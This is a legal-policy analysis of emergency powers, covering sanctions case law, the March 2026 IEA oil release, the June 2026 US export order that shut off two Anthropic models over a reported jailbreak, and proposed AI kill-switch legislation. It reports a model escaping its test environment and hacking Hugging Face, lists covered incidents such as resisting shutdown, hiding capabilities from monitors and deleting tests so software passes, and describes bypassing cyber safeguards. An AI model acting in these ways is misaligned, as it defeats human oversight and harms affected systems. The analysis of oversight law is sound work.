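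The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *Kadi* (2008). It said that it was reviewing only the EU regulation, not the Security Council's resolution, and that every EU measure had to respect fundamental rights even if it carried out a UN obligation. It found that the regulation had violated Kadi's rights to be heard and to effective judicial review, and had restricted his property without giving him a way to put his case. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to him but kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU sent him a summary of reasons and listed him again. He challenged that too and won in 2013, because the authorities had not substantiated any of the allegations. The UN had removed him from its list the year before.

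The British case *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010) concerned both individual rights and the limits of ministers' power. The United Nations Act 1946 let the government make any order that seemed "necessary or expedient" for applying Security Council sanctions, without a vote in Parliament. One order let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. Another automatically froze the assets of everyone on the UN's Al-Qaeda list.

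The UK Supreme Court quashed the first order because it gave ministers more power than the Security Council's decision called for. The Council had asked states to freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts, and had not mentioned suspects. The court struck down the central part of the second order because it left people on the UN list with no effective way to challenge their listing in court. The judges thought Parliament could have authorised this, but not with general words like "necessary or expedient". By then the British government wanted one of the claimants removed from the list, but its own order required it to keep his assets frozen until the UN committee agreed.

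The judges left the 1946 act in force. But they refused to suspend their ruling, because suspending it would have suggested that the orders still had legal force. Parliament rushed through a temporary act by 10 February, two weeks after the judgment, to keep suspected terrorists' assets frozen.

Companies have rights too, though courts allow more interference with them. In 1993 Ireland impounded an airliner that a Turkish company, Bosphorus Airways, had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline, because UN sanctions covered Yugoslav aircraft. Nobody accused Bosphorus of wrongdoing, and the seizure deprived it of most of its lease, but it lost in the EU's Court of Justice in 1996 and in the European Court of Human Rights in 2005. The judges thought the aim of ending a war in the Balkans was important enough to justify the company's loss of the aircraft.

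The Irish courts heard Bosphorus's case, but Kadi had no such hearing on his listing by the UN. A government that orders a refinery to sell or a plant to close is therefore legally safer if it gives reasons, hears the company promptly and lets a domestic court review the order. In a real emergency, the hearing can come after the order. Compensation also helps, and promising it in the statute costs less than disputing it later.

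### Four ways to draft the link

| Drafting choice | Effect of a new international decision | Speed | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | None at home if it goes beyond the text that the legislature approved | Fast for measures already covered; months or years for others | Disputes over whether the old text covers the new decision |
| Moving reference | It applies at home automatically | Hours or days | Delegation; also rights, if nobody at home can review the decision |
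| Domestic finding | An official decides whether to use the power | Days | A court may hold that the facts or the order do not fit the statute |
| Legislative approval | The legislature votes before the power can be used | A day at best, often months | Little on delegation; rights claims can remain |

The risk also depends on what the law makes people do. The EU oil directive's moving reference takes nothing from private companies, so few people have a reason to sue. A moving reference that creates crimes is much riskier. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a criminal penalty in a beef-labelling law because it let a ministry decide which breaches of EU rules would be crimes.

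A fixed reference such as EPCA's section 3(7) is the easiest to defend and suits an agreement that seldom changes, but it works badly where the danger changes faster than the legislature can amend the law. Approval by the legislature is the most democratic option, but after *Chadha* Congress can give it only by passing a full act.

Drafters can combine these methods, and for most emergency powers they probably should. The second invented clause above, for example, could also require the minister to find that the order would help to relieve the shortage, give companies a quick appeal and compensation, and end each order after 60 days unless the legislature extends it. The government could then act within days of the Council's declaration, and the legislature would already have decided what companies might have to do. But ministers could not order a measure missing from the statute, even if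 every government on the Council had voted for it.

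## March 2026: how fast countries carried out the largest oil release

On 11 March 2026 all 32 members of the IEA agreed to offer 400 million barrels of oil from their emergency stocks, and each government then had to carry out the decision under its own law. The United States and Israel had started a war with strikes on Iran on 28 February, and Iran had responded by effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. By 11 March, exports through the strait were below 10 percent of their earlier level, according to the IEA (2026). The strait had carried about 20 million barrels a day in 2025, so the members offered about as much oil as it normally carried in 20 days.

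The decision set no common starting date. Each member would release its oil over a period "appropriate to the national circumstances". The IEA (2026) later listed national contributions totalling 426 million barrels, including 28 million from extra production by Canada and Mexico rather than from stocks.

Governments disagreed about whether the decision bound them, a question American government lawyers had called debatable in 1982. Austria's economics ministry (BMWET) told parliament in its *Bericht an den Nationalrat gemäß § 5 Abs. 5 Energielenkungsgesetz 2012* (2026) that the country had released oil under a statutory power to fulfil international obligations arising from the decisions of international organisations. The Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *Denmark releases oil from the Danish emergency reserves* (2026) described the release as voluntary. A South Korean deputy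 minister, Yang Ghi-wuk, said the IEA's plan was "not an obligation", according to Bernama's *S. Korea Weighs Timing Of Oil Release Amid Possible August Supply Crisis* (2026).

Several countries joined the release without a shortage of their own. The Danish ministry called Denmark's supplies stable, and the British energy secretary said the same of Britain's in a written statement to Parliament, *Thursday 12th March 2026* (Miliband, 2026). The German economics minister said her country's supply was secure, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany ready to release oil from strategic reserves*. A law that could be used only in a domestic shortage might have kept all three from joining.

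### Five national timetables

| Country | Domestic legal step | First oil offered | First oil delivered | Pledge, million barrels | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 March: President authorises a release, carried out as an exchange under section 160 of EPCA | 13 March | 20 March | 172.2 | Over 133 million awarded by 10 June |
| Japan, company stocks | 16 March: ministry cuts the stock duty from 70 to 55 days | 16 March | Oil already in company tanks | 25.8 | Cut extended to 15 June |
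| Japan, state stocks | 16 March: ministry decides to release crude | Late March | 26 March | 54.0 | About 90 million planned in two releases |
| South Korea | 29 May: ministry cuts the stock duty from 40 to 20 days | 29 May | None required | 22.5 | About 12 million counted |
| Germany | 17 March: minister signs a regulation, in force on 19 March | After 19 March | Planned from the end of March | 19.5 | About 4.4 million taken by 18 June |
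| United Kingdom | Lower stock duty under the Energy Act 1976; no date announced | No date announced | No date announced | 13.5 | No figure announced |

The IEA listed the British contribution as 14 million barrels, all from company stocks. Neither Miliband's statement nor the UK government's *UK joins IEA members in coordinated oil stock release* named a statute or a delivery date.

### The American loan

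Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced on 11 March that the President had authorised a release from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States to Release 172 Million Barrels of Oil* (2026). Some traders took this to mean a sale. The department had to repeat on 15 March that it would lend the oil, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Reiterates Oil Reserve Release Will Be in Form of an Exchange* (2026). Employ America, a policy research group, noted that the department used its exchange power, which needs no presidential finding.

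The U.S. Department of Energy invited bids for up to 86 million barrels on 13 March and closed the bidding four days later. It awarded 45.2 million barrels on 20 March and began deliveries the same day, according to its announcement *Energy Department Begins Delivering SPR Barrels at Record Speeds* (2026). The borrowers must return 55 million barrels.

Employ America had expected no deliveries before April, because the department ranked bids by the premium each company offered rather than favouring companies that could collect the oil soonest, as it had in a 2021 exchange. But some oil was delivered before April. Employ America had also warned that the duty to return oil might deter bidders, and the department awarded only a little over half of what it had offered.

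Lending the oil rather than selling it probably did not make the legal process faster. In 2022 President Biden made the finding required for a sale on the same day as the IEA's decision, so a President who wants to sell can act just as quickly.

### Japan and South Korea

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said Japan would act without waiting for the IEA's formal approval, according to ARY News' *Japan to release part of oil reserves ahead of IEA-led decision* (2026). Japan bought about 95 percent of its oil from the Middle East. On 16 March the economics ministry, METI, used two articles of the Oil Stockpiling Act of 1975. According to METI's *Reduction of The Private Oil Stockpiling Obligation* (2026), Article 7 let it reduce the stocks that companies must hold, and Article 31 let it transfer crude oil from state stocks. The ministry gave Japan's coming loss of imports as its main reason and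 said the release would also help the IEA's action.

The company stocks came first because more of them were ready to use. About half were already refined products, whereas most of the state's oil was crude, the minister said in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). The ministry also had to settle contracts and transport for the state oil. Argus, an energy price and news service, reported that by 23 March refiners had almost finished telling the ministry which crude they wanted and how much. Three days later the first state oil flowed by pipeline from a storage base in western Japan to a nearby refinery, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Begins 1st Release of State Oil Reserves in 4 Years* (2026).

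That release of 8.5 million kilolitres, or about 53 million barrels, roughly matched the state's share of Japan's pledge. METI's *Second Release of National Crude Oil Stockpiles* (2026) announced a release of another 5.8 million kilolitres from 1 May. The ministry cancelled a third release because refiners were finding enough oil elsewhere, according to its *Lowered Private Oil Stockpiling Obligation to Be Maintained* (2026).

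South Korea also imports heavily from the same region but chose to wait. It had pledged to release 22.46 million barrels by 9 June. Yang said in late May that the government wanted to keep its own stocks as a "final" card because supplies might run short in August. On 29 May, 79 days after the IEA's decision, the trade ministry halved the stocks that refiners must hold under the Petroleum Business Act. Officials planned to report this to the IEA as a release of 12 million barrels (Vahn and Lee, *South Korea eases refiners’ crude stockpiling mandate under IEA plan*, 2026).

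### What caused the delays

On 15 March the IEA (2026) reported that members in Asia and Oceania would make their stocks available immediately, and members in the Americas and Europe from the end of the month. It did not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that Asia and Oceania needed the oil sooner. *Japan Starts Releasing Oil Reserves* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that Japan expected tanker arrivals to fall sharply by about 20 March. European governments had more time, and the United States had to hold bidding before its oil could leave the reserve by pipeline or ship.

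The type of stock does not explain the gap. A government can free company stocks with a short notice, as Australia began to do on 13 March, according to Argus' *Australia to cut mandated gasoil, gasoline stock levels* (2026). If company stocks made a release faster, Europe should have been ahead, because they made up about 70 percent of its pledge and only 38 percent of the pledge from Asia and Oceania.

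The regional forecast was also only roughly right. The United States delivered oil earlier than the IEA had indicated. South Korea is in the region that was supposed to act immediately, but it was the slowest to take its legal step among those of the five countries that announced a date.

In the United States the legal step was immediate, and the government spent the nine days before the first delivery preparing the offer, receiving bids and awarding contracts. Japan took five days to make its legal decisions and another ten to start moving state crude. Germany's regulation came into force after eight days. The country's stockholding body, the Erdölbevorratungsverband, normally divides the oil into equal weekly lots over four weeks, so companies cannot collect it all at once even when the law allows it.

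Austria's legal procedure was longer, and its ministry published the dates:

- 11 March: the IEA's members adopt the decision by an accelerated written procedure.
- 23 March: the ministry convenes its energy advisory council.
- 25 March: the main committee of the lower house of parliament consents.
- 1 April: the regulation comes into force.
- 20 to 26 April: the stockholding company pumps oil to the refinery at Schwechat, near Vienna.

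The committee voted two days after the council met, so parliamentary consent accounted for little of the three-week delay. A faster procedure would have made little difference to supply. The regulation covered up to 325,000 tonnes, but OMV, the only company in Austria that can refine crude, bought only 56,000 because, according to the BMWET, it already had enough oil to run its refinery at full capacity. The regulation also allowed the resulting fuel to be sold only within Austria, so it could help other countries only by reducing Austria's need for imports.

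### Lowering a duty and selling public oil

Lowering a stock duty permits companies to use more of their oil, but this may make little difference if they already hold far more than the duty requires, as South Korea's refiners did. Officials valued the cut from 40 days to 20 at 12 million barrels, which implies that the old duty was about 24 million. The four big refiners held about 90 million barrels, according to Vahn and Lee. They would have needed some of that to keep their plants running, but they could probably have used a good deal of it before the duty was cut. *Government Eases Mandatory Crude Oil Stockpiling from 40 to 20 Days*, in Asia Business Daily, reported the government as saying that the change did not mean 12 million barrels would be released immediately.

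South Korea did supply state oil by another route. From 31 March it lent crude to refiners whose own cargoes were late, and by 28 May it had delivered 15 million barrels. Refiners had to show that they had already bought oil abroad, and repay the loan when that oil arrived. According to trade ministry guidance reported by S&P Global (2026), the scheme could work "without triggering an outright SPR [strategic petroleum reserve] release". The oil that South Korea planned to count towards its pledge may therefore not have moved, and these loans apparently did not count. The United States counted its own loans towards its pledge.

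Releases from public stocks are easier to track because the seller knows how much it sold, but they are not necessarily large. Germany pledged 2.65 million tonnes but initially offered 600,000, or 23 percent. Reuters' *Germany in talks on extending oil reserve waiver, economy ministry says* reported on 18 June that the market had absorbed this oil and that the ministry saw no reason to release more. Denmark began with a fifth of its share, although its energy agency thought the country could release the full share within 90 days.

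Japan's experience supports using both company and state stocks. Companies had refined fuel ready for customers while officials arranged the slower transfer of state crude. Japan was losing imports, so its refiners also had a reason to use the permission. Korean refiners with ample stocks may not have had such a reason.

### Comparison with earlier releases

The older record is uneven, and the dates do not all measure the same thing.

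| Collective action | Amount agreed | What the record shows about speed |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | 2.5 million barrels a day | United States: first oil 20 days after the President's finding |
| September 2005 | 60 million barrels | United States: first oil from the sale 24 days after the finding, though a loan reached a refiner after one day |
| June 2011 | 60 million barrels | IEA members: release over about three months |
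| March 2022 | About 62 million barrels | United States: finding on the day of the IEA decision; Germany: regulation after 3 days |
| April 2022 | 120 million barrels | United States: finding one day before the IEA agreement; members' release planned over six months |
| March 2026 | 400 million barrels | United States: first oil after 9 days; Germany: regulation signed after 6 days |

The American figures appear to show that releases became faster, but the 1991 and 2005 sales and the 2026 exchange used different procedures, and in 2005 a loan was already much faster than a sale. Germany's minister took twice as long to sign the 2026 regulation as her predecessor's ministry took in March 2022 under the same stock law. Even the longer period was under a week, so the difference is little evidence of whether the law worked.

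The speed of the first delivery is also a poor guide to the speed of the rest. Wright had expected the United States to release 172 million barrels in about 120 days. The reserve held about 415 million barrels on 13 March and 316.5 million on 10 July, its lowest level since 1983, according to S&P Global's *US strategic oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1983* (2026). It had therefore fallen by about 98 million barrels when the planned period was almost over.

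Part of the shortfall arose because the U.S. Department of Energy had not yet awarded contracts for all 172 million barrels. By 10 June it had awarded a little over 133 million and was offering another 40 million, according to its *Energy Department Issues RFP to Advance President Trump’s 172-Million-Barrel Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). Employ America's *Trade the SPR, Save the SPR* later proposed selling up to 39 million barrels under the President's emergency power and, if Congress agreed, spending part of the money on repairs.

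The equipment may become a tighter limit. The reserve is supposed to be able to release 4.4 million barrels a day, but GAO found that releasing about 1 million a day in 2022 already forced staff to make repeated emergency repairs. The department has never formally evaluated the lessons from that release. West Hackberry, which supplied the most oil in the first awards of 2026, was the only site the department had dropped entirely from its $1.4 billion repair programme.

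IEA members had together released 300 million barrels by the end of July, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. That is an average of about 2.1 million barrels a day since the decision, compared with about 18 million a day that had stopped passing through the strait in March. Withdrawals from government stocks slowed from 2.5 million barrels a day in May to 750,000 in July. By then, crude had become easier to find in parts of Asia while refined products were growing scarcer, and about 70 percent of what members had pledged was crude. The slow release late in the crisis is therefore weak evidence of a legal obstacle, because buyers may have wanted refined products instead.

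### What the dates can show about statutes

All five governments had laws in place before the war, and none had to ask its legislature for a new act. This is consistent with the case for standby authority, but there is no country without such a law to compare them with. The five also differed in how much Gulf oil they bought, who owned their stocks and how far the oil had to travel. Six collective actions in 35 years are too few to separate the effect of a statute's wording from the effects of these differences.

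Japan and Australia lowered the amount of oil that companies must keep in stock within five days, and South Korea eventually did much the same with a ministerial notice. South Korean officials said they had waited to save oil for a worse shortage, and did not cite a lack of legal power. They could wait because the IEA's decision had no deadline. Under the 1974 treaty's oil-sharing rules, members would have had 15 days.

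## June 2026: an export law used to shut off two AI models

The governments that released oil in March 2026 used laws their legislatures had written for oil shortages. In June, when U.S. officials decided to keep foreigners from using two AI models, they had no comparable law for AI and used export controls instead. Both models went offline worldwide the same day.

Anthropic, an American AI developer, had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

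Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, with civil and criminal penalties for disobeying, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

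On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Two accounts of the reason

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which is summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a company trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak (a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards). He said this made a cyber weapon operable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

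Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that officials had provided only verbal evidence and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reviewed Amazon's report and then tested other models on the same tasks, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

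Both sides could be right about the jailbreak, since a technique can work and still give an attacker nothing new. Anthropic's own tests support its claim that this one gave attackers nothing new. Its two statements do not mention the request that Sacks said it had refused. If Anthropic did refuse a chance to fix the problem, it has less reason to complain that the order shut the models down suddenly.

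Other motives may have played a part. One news report said officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the report had a single source. Anthropic said nobody had raised the concern with it.

The government was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a federal judge in California found the label to be unlawful retaliation in August. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported that a divided appeals court in Washington later sided with the Pentagon in a related case. Neither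 ruling dealt with the export order.

### How the letter worked

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security normally does this through published rules and lists, but it can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. The bureau used such a letter in August 2022 to restrict the chip designer Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia, according to a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024).

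Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

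The order also relied on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company in California shows confidential technology to an Indian engineer who is not a permanent resident of the United States, American law treats this as an export to India even though nothing has left the country. By applying the order to anyone who used the models, the department in effect treated asking Fable 5 a question and reading the answer as receiving controlled technology.

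### The case for and against the order

The department's argument was strongest for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule controlling exports of certain weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. But ordinary users never receive the weights, because the model runs on servers that send back only its answers. A control on weights would therefore have covered Anthropic's foreign staff who worked with the weights, but not its customers.

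To restrict customers' use of the model, the department had to treat access to it as an export, which went against its own past guidance. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 the bureau said that having potential access to technology did not count as receiving it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Taken with the bureau's opinions, the bill suggests that the department lacked this power, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already has.

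One possible reply from the government was that access to a model might eventually give away much of the technology, because a rival could put huge numbers of questions to the model and use the answers to train its own, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work back from the program to its source code.

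Rozenshtein raises the other reply, that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. If Fable 5 explained how to build a restricted hacking tool, the user would receive information necessary to make it. This argument is better because the answer does reach the user. But it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, while the letter covered every use of both models, including drafting a contract.

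The order's worldwide reach was also hard to reconcile with section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in particular countries. A Canadian programmer working for a legal software company has little to do with that. The department could have argued that spies lie about who they are and that Anthropic could not tell them from other users. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would need a justification of this kind, which would depend on how well the safeguards worked, and that was disputed.

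In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked on 18 June whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked what evidence it had and what would make it lift the order.

The order's legal basis was therefore plausible for foreign employees who handled the weights, but doubtful for everyone else, on whom the order had most of its effect.

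### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic obeyed the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Fable 5 and employed Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. It argued that the department had exceeded its statutory powers.

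Legion would have had a difficult case to make in court even if the department had misread its own rules. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. Legion would probably have had to show that the department had acted entirely outside its powers or had violated the Constitution.

The case ended without a ruling. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped the case once it had access again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm of Legion's lawyers. The department could therefore send a similar letter with no court ruling for or against it.

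### Whether export law could stop a training run

To halt training, a government would need to stop companies from making new models, which is different from restricting who uses existing ones. If an American company trains a model at a data centre in Texas, employs only citizens and permanent residents, and keeps the weights in the building, there is no export for the department to license. The letter to Anthropic also covered "in-country" transfers, but in the export regulations that phrase means transfers within a foreign country.

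One rule in the regulations, section 744.6, does not depend on an export. It requires Americans to get a licence before they support certain activities, such as developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or helping the military intelligence services of certain countries. "Support" includes any work that a person knows may assist one of these activities. The rule could cover an American who trained a model for a foreign intelligence service. It would be hard to apply to a company training a general commercial model, because the company would have to know that its work might assist one of the listed activities.

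Export law could still disrupt a training run, since AI companies employ many foreign researchers. A letter barring them from accessing the weights might force a company to pause while it reorganised its teams. But the company could then continue with American staff, and one that employed few foreigners would be barely affected.

### The Defense Production Act

In their 2024 survey for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and colleagues asked whether existing statutes would let the government license the training and release of advanced AI models. They answered no, but thought several statutes could provide part of that authority. They put the Defense Production Act first.

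Title I of that act lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. In theory, officials could allocate AI chips only to companies that met safety conditions, or order a company to do other work before training a dangerous model. The government had not used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it used the related power to have its own orders filled first, but the aim was to increase production of masks and ventilators.

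Critics objected when President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make companies report on their training runs, arguing that the act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found that argument unconvincing against a reporting rule, because safety testing is part of making a product. The argument is much stronger against an order to stop making the product. A court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably want a clearer word than "allocate" to uphold such an order.

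The act has become less useful for AI since the survey. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the duty to report training runs. The allocation power will also end on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends the act again.

The antitrust defence in section 708 does not expire with the rest of the act. The survey suggests it could cover an agreement among AI companies to pause training or limit how fast their training runs grow. This may be the most practical existing power to halt training, but it works only if the companies want to stop.

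### The emergency statutes

IEEPA, the emergency law used to impose the 2025 tariffs, still lets the President prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could perhaps use it to stop foreign customers from renting American computers to train AI models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under IEEPA that would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one might be training a powerful model.

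To use IEEPA against the company in Texas, the government would have to find a foreign interest in the training run. It might point to foreign investors, but a court could reasonably doubt that Congress meant an emergency law to cover a company's whole domestic business because of one overseas shareholder. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", which might include a model or its answers. Partly for that reason, the Harvard Law Review essay describes IEEPA as an even weaker basis than export law for the June order.

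Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 can apply even when no foreign party is involved. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the President can use it to close or take control of any device that emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Many computers emit radiation in that range, and an AI system can help someone navigate. Read literally, the section might therefore let the President shut down a data centre.

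This reading is weak. Congress added the words about navigation in 1951 because it feared that enemy aircraft could find their targets by following radio signals. Bullock and colleagues considered such a use of the section unprecedented and unlikely, and they note that some data centres might fall outside it anyway because they send and receive data through optical fibre. A President who tried it would be using a 1951 phrase about navigation to control one of the country's most valuable industries, and courts have grown more suspicious of that kind of argument since 2024.

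The government could avoid some of these problems by attaching safety conditions to its contracts. Bullock and colleagues thought courts would probably accept such conditions in contracts that involve AI, but a company can escape them by giving up government work. So a President would have several ways to make a training run slower or less profitable, but no clear power to order the company in Texas to stop.

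### How the order began and ended

The June order took effect within hours, whereas the first oil from the American reserve took nine days to arrive in March. The speed depended on the kind of product as well as on the law, because Anthropic could comply by switching off access to its own service. As Maldonado points out in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, if Anthropic had published the weights for anyone to download, the government could not have recalled them with a letter.

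Customers had no warning, and whether Anthropic had any depends on whether Sacks was right about the earlier request. In its statement of 12 June, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Bills to create such powers followed.

The order also partly undermined its own purpose. It cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, and covered foreign staff at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem.

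Maldonado argues that the government could have disclosed the jailbreak to Anthropic in confidence, set a deadline for fixing it, and acted only if the company failed. She cites the return of Mythos 5 for about 100 approved institutions as proof that narrower options existed, but this is weak evidence because Mythos 5 had been restricted to selected partners from the start. Fable 5 is a better example, because Anthropic trained a new filter for it in under three weeks. By Anthropic's account, the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. A short deadline might therefore have achieved the same result without a shutdown, though it is less clear whether Anthropic would have worked as fast with its models still online.

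The order had no end date, unlike an oil-sharing order under EPCA, and the department never published the conditions for lifting it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that when Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then, Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. An order with no stated conditions gives officials considerable leverage to obtain such promises, even ones unrelated to the original problem.

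The government's use of the export law may also have affected companies that never received a letter. On 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, released its model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

Hoefer distinguishes two standards the government might have been using. Under the first, it restricts a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do. Anthropic's finding that even Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit would have been a strong reason to lift the order immediately. Under the second, it restricts any model with a dangerous capability, even if other models have it too, and only better safeguards would justify lifting the order. The department lifted the order after Anthropic built its new filter, which fits the second standard better, but it did not apply the same controls to the other models that could do the same thing.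 The next company to receive such a letter will not know whether to show officials that rival models can do the same thing or to build a better filter.

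## 2026: laws and bills that would let governments stop AI systems

On 23 July 2026, less than six weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill for shutting down AI systems, H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). When they announced it, they complained that the department had needed to "awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Other American legislators and members of the British Parliament made their own proposals that year. The EU and China already had laws that let officials take some AI services off the market.

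### The AI Kill Switch Act

The sponsors' draft of 13 July, on the US House of Representatives website, covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting the company's affiliates.

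The act would not apply to a start-up that had spent $2 billion training an unreleased model, however dangerous the model might be, because the start-up would have no customers and no revenue from the model. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, and could perhaps use those updates to cover such a company.

A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its system from answering, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. That is slow for an emergency law; governments have 24 hours to notify the WHO of a serious outbreak.

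The act lists four kinds of covered incident, and excludes anything that happens during structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

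The last category is very broad. A programming agent told to make software pass its tests might delete the tests. That is arguably an unintended goal, and the definition does not require harm. The main safeguard is that the government's response must be proportionate.

An order would work like this:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
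2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which can include a full shutdown.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and records, warns users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order. Officials check this by audit or inspection, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. Its petition does not suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.
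5. The company has 60 days from the order to seek review in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

A company could therefore be offline for a week before it heard back from the Secretary. Only the company can use these procedures, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would have no express right to a hearing. The draft sets no end date for an order.

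A company that disobeyed an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, and other violations would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. At the $20 million maximum, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from its system in 25 days. The Secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance to be heard before imposing a penalty, but could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

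#### Whether it fits the events that inspired it

Lieu's office said that the bill addressed problems raised by the June shutdown of Anthropic's models and by a recent incident in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The June case does not fit the text well. Officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody alleged deaths, large losses or interference with a shutdown. The Secretary would have had to argue that a model doing what a user asked was pursuing a goal Anthropic had not intended.

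In the second case, OpenAI could have cited the exclusion for structured testing. The government would have had a good answer, because the draft defines red-teaming, the main kind of testing the exclusion is meant to cover, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the model had left that environment.

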